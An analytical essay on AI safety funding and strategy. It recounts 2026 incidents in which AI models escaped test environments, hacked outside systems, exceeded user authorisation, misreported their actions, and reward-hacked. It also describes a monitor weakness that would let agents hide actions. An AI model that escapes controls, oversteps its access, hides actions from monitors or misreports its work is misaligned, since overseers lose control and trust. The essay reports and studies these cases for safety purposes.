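AI companies probably hold the most useful evidence about RLHF. OpenAI could train the same model twice on the same budget, once by imitation and once with RLHF, then compare the average quality of the answers and how often hostile users can provoke an embarrassing one. If the two models did about equally well on both measures, Christiano would be right that RLHF contributed little to ChatGPT's success. Planning documents from other companies would show when they intended to try the method. If Google had scheduled a similar project for the middle of 2023, safety researchers brought RLHF forward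 by months rather than years.

Google and Microsoft presumably had budgets for 2023 before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Comparing those budgets with what the companies spent could show how much investment ChatGPT caused, which would test the $10 billion figure. It would not show by how many weeks $10 billion of investment speeds up AI, because Christiano and the critic both guessed at that conversion.

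Computing power provides a better conversion for some methods. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's spending on it quadruples every year. Suppose a developer's computing power grows at that rate, and a safety team finds a technique that cuts the computing needed to train a given model by 5%. The developer can then train that model slightly earlier:

> time gained = 12 months × ln(1 ÷ 0.95) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 0.44 months

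That is about 13 days, for one developer, if nobody else would have found the technique. If another team would have found it a year later, the 13 days are only a temporary lead. Independent engineers could take a random sample of safety papers, ask developers which of the techniques they use in training, and repeat this calculation for each technique they use. The total would be an evidence-based estimate of B, though it would leave out investment and the founding of companies. Developers might refuse to answer, since their answers would help their rivals.

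For evaluations, researchers could write two sets of similar tasks, publish one and keep the other secret. If scores rose faster on the published set, that would mean developers were training for the test. That alone would not be acceleration, because a model can learn to pass a test without becoming better at anything else. It would be worrying if scores on both sets rose unusually fast soon after publication, compared with scores on skills that had no published test.

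All of these measurements concern how much sooner AI arrives. They would not determine C, which depends on what governments, companies and researchers would do with an extra month. A donor who expects them to waste it can tolerate much more spillover than one who expects them to use it to agree on a treaty.

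## Whether deliberate decisions have changed what AI companies do

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training because of safety problems. We wouldn't expect this if competition completely determined the course of AI, because a company that stops training gives its rivals time to catch up. But a pause can be good for business, since a company whose product has just harmed somebody may lose customers if it carries on as before. So for each decision we have to ask whether a company interested only in profit would have done the same.

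### The Hugging Face incident and what followed

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI asked Redwood Research to examine the breach. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Redwood concluded the models were trying to get a high score, not carrying out a longer-term scheme. The incident was a warning sign because the failure was public and the damage was limited.

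OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to investigate its own tests, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Somebody had left internet access open by mistake in a test environment run by another organisation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had been strengthening its security since April but had overlooked tests, especially those run by outsiders. Without the failure at OpenAI, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find these cases.

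More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta then signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. Some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses the companies announced soon afterwards. It may have influenced them, but OpenAI had already begun to restrict its models immediately after the breach.

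### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then restored this access one kind of work at a time. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with a reward for success) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It said it needed the time to secure its research systems and monitor more of what its models did. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. On 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

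The breach was only one of OpenAI's reasons. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. So OpenAI would probably have slowed some of its work even if nobody had hacked Hugging Face.

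The new safeguards did not prevent another failure. On 20 September a research model in training got round the controls that should have kept it offline and reached a public chatbot. Monitors alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause the activity if a model had probably crossed a critical security boundary and they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this was such a case, the company reacted more slowly than it had planned.

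OpenAI then stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) links the decision to other incidents, in which agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. OpenAI's later account supports the explanation that the model's escape on 20 September caused the pause. In a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company said it had resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which means the pause began on the day of the escape.

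During those 11 days OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some of them reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. Since the pause, its most advanced models have trained offline and practised browsing on stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

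### Were the pauses good business?

A company interested only in profit could have had several reasons for these pauses. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and another breach could have frightened investors. The pauses were also partial. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched two new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the week after 20 September. OpenAI was therefore still releasing products while the training of its most capable models was on hold, and it may have been able to use some of the idle chips to serve customers.

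The only outside estimate of cost is small for a company of OpenAI's size. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) thought the computing used to investigate the breach had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. This leaves out the cost of the delay, which OpenAI called "great" without giving a figure. The two pauses lasted 25 days altogether. They probably delayed OpenAI's next models by less than that, because other research continued, and they delayed the whole field by even less if other developers kept training.

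The new monitoring is a continuing expense, although it requires a fifth more computing only for the work that OpenAI monitors. It also has commercial value, since a company that catches unauthorised activity by its agents early is less likely to have to apologise to another affected company like Hugging Face. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about such activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

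Employees make the two explanations harder to separate. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Its head of safety systems and several other senior people had already left. If OpenAI paused to keep its researchers, it acted in its own interest, but pausing was in its interest only because some researchers were willing to give up very well-paid jobs. Their decisions changed what was profitable for the company, as a law or a boycott might.

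### What Anthropic stopped, before and after July

After the incidents in its own tests, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It also stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. (An environment is a set of tasks and the simulated tools a model can use on them.) The company used the time to build a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape. By 31 August, both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed, but some environments still needed human review.

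Anthropic had also held back some work before July. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had begun to show signs of reward hacking, or finding ways to earn the reward without doing the task. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Around the same time it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

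The summer's scandals can't explain decisions Anthropic made in the spring, but profit still might. A model that has learned to cheat is a worse product, and anyone who stole Mythos would have taken one of the company's most valuable assets. We can therefore conclude from the early dates that Anthropic didn't need a public failure to make it act, but not that it acted against its commercial interest.

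The clean-up probably made the models safer. To find out what might have happened without it, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it would give advice on making bioweapons if this satisfied the program grading its answers. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved less badly in the simulated cyberattacks. The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit, because flawed environments would normally be only a small part of training, and Anthropic was evaluating its own precautions. But it gives a plausible way for a decision about quality control to change how dangerous a model is.

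### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised, without asking, and it did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

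Customers would have noticed these faults. An agent that edits the wrong database and then denies it is hard to sell to a bank, so a company interested only in profit might well have waited too. Waiting was also easier for OpenAI than it would have been a month earlier, because it had just released GPT-6 Astra.

On the other hand, the new model was better at something customers want. Jain said it was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. OpenAI chose a model that reliably stayed within its limits over a more persistent one, and did so a day before its annual developer conference, where a new model would have attracted a lot of attention. This is some evidence that safety staff influenced the decision, but it would be stronger if we knew how much revenue OpenAI expected to lose.

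Cancelling a release also does less than it may seem to, because the company can still use what it learns from the model to train the next one. And the decision depended on OpenAI's own tests, when other testers can get different results. For example, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date and released it, but the UK's AI Security Institute found that it was more likely than two of OpenAI's earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

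### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its safeguards. It removed this pledge when it revised the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

This is the clearest case in which competition won, and Amodei had more or less predicted it. Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei* quotes him as writing that the commercial race would make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks", meaning the risk that AI systems act against people's wishes. Amodei thought legislation was the only solution.

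But the revision is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. A company that wanted only revenue would have dropped a promise that might one day force it to stop selling its best product, but so might a company that cared only about safety, if it believed that pausing alone would let a more reckless rival take the lead. Both companies would be responding to competitors, but they would behave differently if they had a large lead, because only the second would then have a good reason to slow down.

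The written policy was also a poor guide to what Anthropic did next. In mid-August the company said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused part of their training. It did so even though it had dropped a promise to stop in dangerous circumstances.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it improves its models, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step by itself, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators don't directly slow a company down, so this was probably the easiest of the three steps to take. Amodei made the harder steps depend on other people. That is reasonable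 if one company's restraint would mostly help its rivals, but somebody who wanted credit for caution without losing customers might propose the same thing.

Checking for dangers is easier for a company than slowing down, but it could still be valuable, because a company can't slow down in response to a danger it hasn't noticed. Anthropic later acknowledged that its checks before release had not shown how badly its models might behave. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems as a pilot and found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but in October the two organisations said they had not verified this.

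### The White House accord

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted the US government to help build a way to slow AI down. President Trump said in late September that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes", and that people wanted to stop its progress because it was ahead of China. His vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

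This was a decision as well as another result of competition. Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown. A president who took the risk more seriously could have cited the same lead over China as a reason the country could slow down. Trump had also just agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers, so rivalry did not rule out all cooperation.

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four layers of oversight:

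- Each company monitors its models during training and use, for example to prevent them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems.
- An independent outsider assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the outsider.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so a company could choose a lenient auditor.

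According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the signatories met on 3 December and committed to forming the internal team and hiring the external auditor by the end of 2026, and to having minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have the board committee review their compliance by then.

Signing the accord was probably in the companies' interest. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with outside evaluators, and all six companies may have hoped that a voluntary agreement would make stricter laws less likely. The accord would be better evidence of a costly decision if a company delayed a profitable model because its auditor found a fault. The Hugging Face incident helped to produce internal controls and promises of audits within a few months, but it did not lead to a federal law that could make a company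 stop.

### Laws that apply whether or not restraint pays

Some other governments have made rules that companies can't abandon when a rival pulls ahead:

- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state.
- **New York's RAISE Act** will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, and developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.
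- **The EU's AI Act** requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It can also restrict a model or order a company to withdraw it.

The two American laws mainly require companies to disclose information. They could still lead to restraint, because a company that has to report a breach within days has more reason to prevent one. The European Commission's powers can affect a release directly, but the Commission would have to be willing to use them against companies whose products many Europeans rely on.

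Companies may support AI safety laws because they sincerely want to be careful or because the laws would give them an advantage over competitors. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* calls for changes to SB 53 that would require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI had already paid for this kind of monitoring, so the change would cost it relatively little and might cost some of its competitors more. The same rule would also protect a company that sincerely wanted to be careful from falling behind less careful competitors. Support for a requirement that OpenAI did not yet meet would be better evidence of sincerity.

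Laws can also arrive too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow. New York's legal duties, for instance, will begin almost six months after the breach at Hugging Face.

### How to tell self-interest from a costly decision

A pause can be expensive and still be the most profitable choice. Suppose that stopping for two weeks costs a company $200 million, and that another breach would cost it $2 billion in lost customers and lawsuits. If the pause lowers the probability of a breach by 15 percentage points, it saves the company $300 million on average, so even a company that cared only about profit would pause. If it lowers the probability by only 5 points, it saves $100 million, and the company needs some other reason to stop. These figures are invented, and to do the same calculation for OpenAI we would need its own estimates of the cost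 of the delay and of another breach.

Without those estimates, the best evidence is restraint that lasts while rivals gain. Each extra week of a pause tends to cost more as customers move to a competitor, but it may add little protection against a breach once engineers have fixed the most obvious faults. None of the pauses in 2026 lasted long enough to be a good test. OpenAI and Anthropic also both held back some of their work that summer, so neither trained at full speed throughout while the other held back.

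OpenAI's decision to train its most advanced models offline may become a better test. If a competitor's agents, trained on the live internet, turn out to be much better at using it, OpenAI will lose sales for as long as it keeps its rule. If it keeps the rule for a year despite this, self-interest will be a much less convincing explanation. If it drops the rule within weeks without new evidence of safety, competition will again have overridden a deliberate decision. GPT-6.1 Astra could provide a similar test if a rival releases something better and OpenAI then has to decide whether to keep the same standard for the model's successor.

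Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needs predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify, and that companies should use the extra time to build serious preventative controls. Verification would also help to distinguish between the two explanations. At present we mostly learn about a pause from the company that made it, often after it is over. An evaluator inside the company could record when training stopped, what work continued, and what managers expected the company to lose by pausing.

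If a company gave up its restraint under pressure, that would show that it is hard for one company to be careful alone, as Anthropic's dropped pledge already suggests. It wouldn't prove that decisions are useless.

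## Comparing proposals for a grant or a job

A donor choosing among projects can start with what experts recommend. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. Of the 515 people invited, many of whom had written important papers in these areas, 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025.

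### How experts rank the options

Respondents rated the areas they knew about from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree") on two statements:

- Importance: solving the area's main problems and putting the solutions into use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion of economic damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

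O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score they call "promise", which can be at most 25. These six areas scored highest:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities will appear as models get larger | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
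| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| Finding abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |

Theory about how neural networks learn came near the bottom. One such area is the study of why networks often work well with far more adjustable numbers than they seem to need. The donor's alignment theory has a different aim, so these low scores are only weak evidence against it. The two-year limit also counts against any theory that might need eight years. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions may have disadvantaged long-term work.

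Some areas scored well on importance but badly on tractability. Controlling access to a model and its interfaces, for example, scored 4.75 and 2.75. O'Brien and colleagues think such security work needs larger and longer programmes, which governments may have to pay for.

The exact order of the areas means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have come third. The scale also understates large differences, because the highest possible score is only 25 times the lowest, while one project might easily be a thousand times as valuable as another.

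For a donor, the larger problem is that the score leaves out displacement and spillover. Respondents judged whether $10 million would lead to progress, but not whether a company would have made the same progress anyway. Three of the top five areas are tests for dangerous abilities, and companies already run basic versions of these tests. O'Brien and colleagues still consider such tests underfunded, and they give a good reason for paying outsiders to run them, since a developer may want to satisfy regulators by understating what its model can do. As for spillover, one respondent worried that research in the top area would also help people build more capable AI, which could offset its safety benefits.

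The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* is more recent and had about twice as many contributors, but it lists priorities without ranking them. Its contributors consider three kinds of research especially urgent:

- preventing misuse, such as cyberattacks and fake sexual images, and limiting the damage when prevention fails;
- making models safer when anyone can download and alter them;
- designing tests and controls that still work when a model can tell that somebody is testing it.

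They also made societal resilience a separate field of research in 2026, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. The IAPS survey covered work on models and their immediate surroundings, so it mostly left resilience out.

The *Singapore Consensus* prioritises both defences against prompt injection and hardware that could prove compliance with an agreement, so the donor can't use it to choose between her first and third proposals. Neither list covers advocacy, because both exclude policy work. For every technical grant, though, the donor should consider the contributors' point that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so better methods will not be enough unless developers also have stronger reasons to use them.

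### Whether money, people or time is scarce

Experts can agree that an area is important without agreeing on what it lacks. A grant can achieve a lot in a field with ten good teams and no money, but may just raise salaries in a field with plenty of money and no more good teams to fund.

Money for AI-related causes is growing quickly. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, pledged to give $1 billion over the next year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). It gave $7.6 million in 2024. The foundation has also promised to spend $25 billion, but has not said when. Much of this money will go to causes other than AI safety, including medical research and the effects of AI on jobs. Even its programme on "AI resilience" covers the safety of young users and preparation for natural epidemics in addition to safer models, Observer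 reports.

Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the company plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. The company's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth another $112 billion.

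The fund may do little for AI safety, though. Bradley Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that Anthropic will keep its safety and interpretability research inside the company and use the fund for other kinds of giving. Anthropic also says that the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political donations. So the fund could pay for the same verification research as the donor, but not for lobbying for stricter rules.

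Wealth from AI may soon add about $40 billion a year to charitable giving. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, gave this figure to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He based it on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who expected the share sales at Anthropic and OpenAI to create about $370 billion of charitable assets. Giving away 10% of that each year would come to $37 billion. Spear's' *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy* reports that her estimates go as high as $100 billion a year. These projections cover every cause that people with AI wealth might support, including malaria and animal welfare. Coefficient Giving expected to give away about $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes.

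Even 2% of $40 billion would be $800 million a year for technical AI safety research, or about $1.3 million for each of the roughly 620 full-time technical safety researchers counted in 2025. Some of that could buy computing power, but the field would soon need more people who could use the money well.

There are already signs that talented people are scarce. Berger says that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* asks whether donors can find enough talented people to absorb the new wealth. The IAPS survey seems to be evidence against this, since five respondents said the main obstacle to testing for dangerous abilities was a lack of funding for top talent. But they answered in early 2025, before most of these pledges, and they wanted the money for people.

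A charity can prepare for this problem before the money arrives. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months looking for what would stop it from growing quickly. Recipients need a mobile phone to get the money, so it is building a supply chain that can deliver many more phones. The AI safety equivalent might be training research managers, or hiring grant-makers who can tell a good proposal on alignment theory from a bad one. A donor with $10 million might achieve more this way than by giving to a field that billionaires are about to fund.

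The new money may arrive late. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Spear's quotes an adviser who, before Anthropic's listing, had seen no hard evidence that donors were committing billions to large problems. The donor, by contrast, can spend her $10 million now. If a larger foundation would fund the same verification team in 18 months, her grant lets the team start 18 months earlier, which is most valuable if governments might negotiate an agreement soon.

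### Paying for results

An advance market commitment lets a donor spend a lot of money without first choosing a team to fund. The donor promises to buy a product if anybody makes one that meets her conditions. Governments and the Gates Foundation used this method to encourage companies to supply pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries, and some people have proposed it for AI safety.

Suppose several donors promise $50 million for a monitor that catches 95% of AI agents' attempts to escape from a test environment, with no more than one false alarm in 10,000 tasks. An independent laboratory would run the test, and the winner would have to let every developer use the monitor. The donors wouldn't need to guess which team was most likely to succeed, and they would pay nothing if every team failed.

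The method works only if the donors can describe success in advance. A company might build a monitor that passes the laboratory's test but misses new kinds of escape. Nobody could write good conditions for the alignment theory, because experts would disagree about whether a proposed theory was correct. Small teams also have to pay their staff for years before they can win anything, so they may need ordinary grants as well. Displacement is still a problem too, because if customers would soon have persuaded three companies to build the monitor, the donors will have spent $50 million on something that would have been built without them.

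### Donors whose wealth depends on AI companies

The new donors are rich because investors expect AI companies to make enormous profits. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that funding for independent scrutiny of AI will therefore rise and fall with the value of the companies being scrutinised. Redwood Research, which helped OpenAI investigate the Hugging Face breach, received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient's main funders made their fortune from Facebook, but Coefficient now expects to grow partly because of wealth from AI.

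The amounts can change very quickly. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion. By April 2026 investors valued the whole company at $852 billion, at which an undiluted 26% stake would have been worth about $220 billion, though it could lose value just as fast.

A fall in AI companies' share prices would be most harmful if an AI accident caused it. If a serious accident halved those prices and donors halved their grants in response, outside investigators would lose funding just when governments most needed their help. A donor can protect a research group from this by selling shares early and paying for several years in advance. The group can also look for other funders, including some with no money in AI.

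However, the donor also has a reason to keep the shares. If AI progresses faster than expected, the shares will probably rise, and safety work may become more urgent. If progress stalls, she will have less money but also less need to spend it on AI safety. Keeping the shares works well if the risk grows gradually with the technology, but badly if it first appears as an accident. It is hard to know which to expect, so she should at least sell enough to cover the grants she has already promised.

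Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with than falling prices. A treaty that stopped the training of more capable models could make AI shares much less valuable, so a foundation that owned them could lose money if the verification work it funded succeeded. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who founded Coefficient Giving, reportedly moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit to avoid personally profiting from them. The non-profit's future grants might still depend on the share price, though. A group that wants to criticise Anthropic should therefore ask where its donors' money comes from and what would happen if those donors withdrew it.

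### When AI systems do the research

The shortage of people may not last if AI systems take over much of the work. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments look for ways to encourage researchers to use AI models to speed up reliability and security research in particular. Safety researchers can already ask an AI agent to write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results.

How much an AI agent speeds up a project depends on the work it can't do. Suppose a project takes a person 12 months, with ten spent running experiments and two spent on judgement, meaning choosing the question and checking the results. If AI makes the experiments ten times as fast, they take one month and the whole project takes three, which is four times as fast. Judgement now takes two of those three months, and making the experiments faster still would save at most one more month. A donor who wants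 to speed up the project much further therefore needs to pay for better judgement.

Work is easiest to automate when a computer can score the result. An AI system could try 500 ways to reduce successful jailbreaks, measure each one overnight and keep the best. It could not easily do the same for alignment theory, because no program can check whether a new definition of "agency" is the right one. If AI does most of the easily measured work first, the remaining problems will be those where people disagree about what counts as progress.

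High scores may also be misleading. The models that broke into Hugging Face seem to have been trying to get a high score. An automated researcher that does the same might find a flaw in its test and report a large improvement that makes no real model safer. People can guard against this by keeping some tests secret, trying the winning method on models the AI researcher never saw, and reading its code. All three take skilled people's time. The *Singapore Consensus* raises the related problem that developers already use AI to oversee other AI, and their staff may struggle to understand and check that oversight.

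Automation makes projects with easily measured results less attractive to donors, because AI companies own the best models and can run thousands of copies. If AI will be able to do a project for a tenth of the cost in two years, the donor should usually wait, unless people need the result sooner. Secret tests and people who can judge confusing research become more valuable, because automated work is much less useful without them.

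### A formula and an invented example

The donor can now combine the main considerations in one rough formula:

> value = p × R × (1 − d) × (1 − e)

Here p is the chance that the project succeeds, and R is how much success would reduce the risk of catastrophe. We can measure R in hundredths of a percentage point. Displacement is d, and e is the harm from spillover as a share of the project's safety value.

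The formula multiplies (1 − d) by (1 − e) because displacement reduces both the benefit and the harm.

Suppose the donor is comparing three projects that would each cost $10 million. All the inputs in this table are invented:

| Project | p | R | d | e | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability method | 0.6 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.08 |
| Treaty verification | 0.1 | 30 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.70 |
| Long-shot theory | 0.05 | 60 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 2.28 |

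If the donor looked only at p × R, the reliability method would score 6 and the other two would score 3 each. The IAPS survey measured something close to this, since respondents rated how much a solution would help and how likely money was to produce progress. Once she allows for displacement and spillover, the reliability method comes last. Most of the change comes from displacement, because companies would have done 80% of the work anyway.

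She may be wrong about that 80%. If companies would do only 30% of the work, the reliability method is worth 0.6 × 10 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 3.78 and comes first. It ties with treaty verification when companies would do half of the work (d = 0.5), so the donor only needs to judge whether they would do more or less than that. The section on how much safety work companies do without outside money has evidence on this.

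Spillover could also change the ranking. If e were 1 for the reliability method, the harm from faster AI would cancel the method's whole safety benefit, whatever its other scores. Research on how far safety work has sped up AI gives no precise figure for e, but a donor can often tell whether a project's e is closer to 0.1 or to 1 by asking whether a developer could use the results to train a more capable model.

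The gap between the scores for verification and theory is too small to matter. If the theory had a 6% chance of success instead of 5%, it would score 2.74 and rank above verification, and nobody can judge a new theory precisely enough to tell 5% from 6%. The donor should treat the two proposals as equal and choose on other grounds, such as which team she trusts more.

#### What it is worth to find out

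The donor can also use the formula to decide how much to spend on investigating. Suppose she thinks the reliability method's displacement is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.3. Its expected value is then 2.43, halfway between 1.08 and 3.78. That is less than verification's 2.70, so without further evidence she would fund verification.

Now suppose she can find out the true displacement before deciding. Half the time she will learn that it is 0.3, fund the reliability method and get 3.78. Otherwise she will fund verification and get 2.70. Her average is 3.24, which is 0.54 more than she would get without finding out. Since $10 million of verification is worth 2.70, knowing the displacement is worth about $2 million. Hiring someone for a month to interview company engineers would cost far less, although companies may not tell the truth about their plans.

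#### Mistakes to avoid

R has to include the chance that people use the results. Suppose a treaty would reduce risk by 3 percentage points, or 300 hundredths of a point, but governments have only a 10% chance of agreeing to one even if inspectors have a method that works. Then R for verification is 30. If the donor entered 300, verification would seem ten times as valuable as it is.

The four numbers can also depend on one another. Displacement (d) should estimate what other people would have done in the cases where the project succeeds. The theory might succeed because alignment is easier than most experts think, in which case another group would probably have solved it soon afterwards. Then d would be higher than you would guess from the field's current neglect.

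The donor should write down her reasons before she sees the total. If she already likes a project, she can easily raise p from 5% to 10%, which doubles the result. Two people can also estimate the inputs separately and then discuss only the one they disagree on most.

### Why advocacy is harder to score

The donor's fourth proposal, policy advocacy, doesn't fit the formula well because a campaign has more possible outcomes than success or failure. Legislators may pass a weaker version of the proposed rule, or exempt the companies that matter most. A campaign can also make things worse by provoking political opposition. So she has to estimate each outcome separately and add up the estimates.

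Suppose a campaign has a 5% chance of producing a rule worth 100 in the same units, and a 10% chance of causing a backlash that does 30 units of harm. Its expected value is 5 − 3 = 2 before accounting for displacement, which is close to the theory's score. If the chance of a backlash is 17%, the expected value is slightly below zero. A backlash is so hard to predict that the donor's estimate could easily be wrong by seven percentage points.

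Displacement is also difficult to estimate when several groups work toward the same result. If twelve groups campaign for a law and it passes by three votes, each can plausibly claim that it would have failed without them, but if they share the credit, none can claim all of it. The donor can ask what her group would do that no other group does. Perhaps it employs the only lawyer who has drafted a rule on reporting AI incidents, or knows legislators who distrust the larger groups.

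A campaign can also affect the value of other projects. If it raised the chance of a treaty from 10% to 12%, R for verification would rise from 30 to 36, and the verification project's value would rise from 2.70 to 3.24. The donor gets that extra 0.54 only if both projects go ahead. She will miss it if she scores each project as though the other didn't exist, and she will count it twice if she adds it to both scores.

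The comparison should still include advocacy. A donor who funds only projects she can score easily will neglect laws, which might affect every developer at once. She should use a wide range of estimates for advocacy and look more closely at who will run the campaign. Advocacy may also stay short of money for longer than research, since some large funds have ruled out political spending.

### Working for a company or for an outside institute

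A researcher can ask the same four questions when comparing job offers, such as one from a frontier developer's safety team and one from an independent institute that tests AI models.

The company will probably give her a better chance of success (p), because she can use its newest models and a lot of computing power. She may also find it easier to get her results into a product. The institute has less computing power and may wait months for access to a model. But its results can help several developers and regulators, and people have more reason to believe them, so R may be higher there.

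If she turns down a job, the employer will usually hire someone else, so her impact is the difference between her work and that person's. If the company has 40 strong applicants, she may add little, even though the position is important. If the institute has been trying to fill its job for a year, almost all her work there would otherwise go undone. Where the runner-up goes next also matters. An excellent runner-up for the company job might go to the institute instead, which would reduce the difference between her two choices.

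These inputs are again invented:

| Job | p | R | d | e | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety team | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
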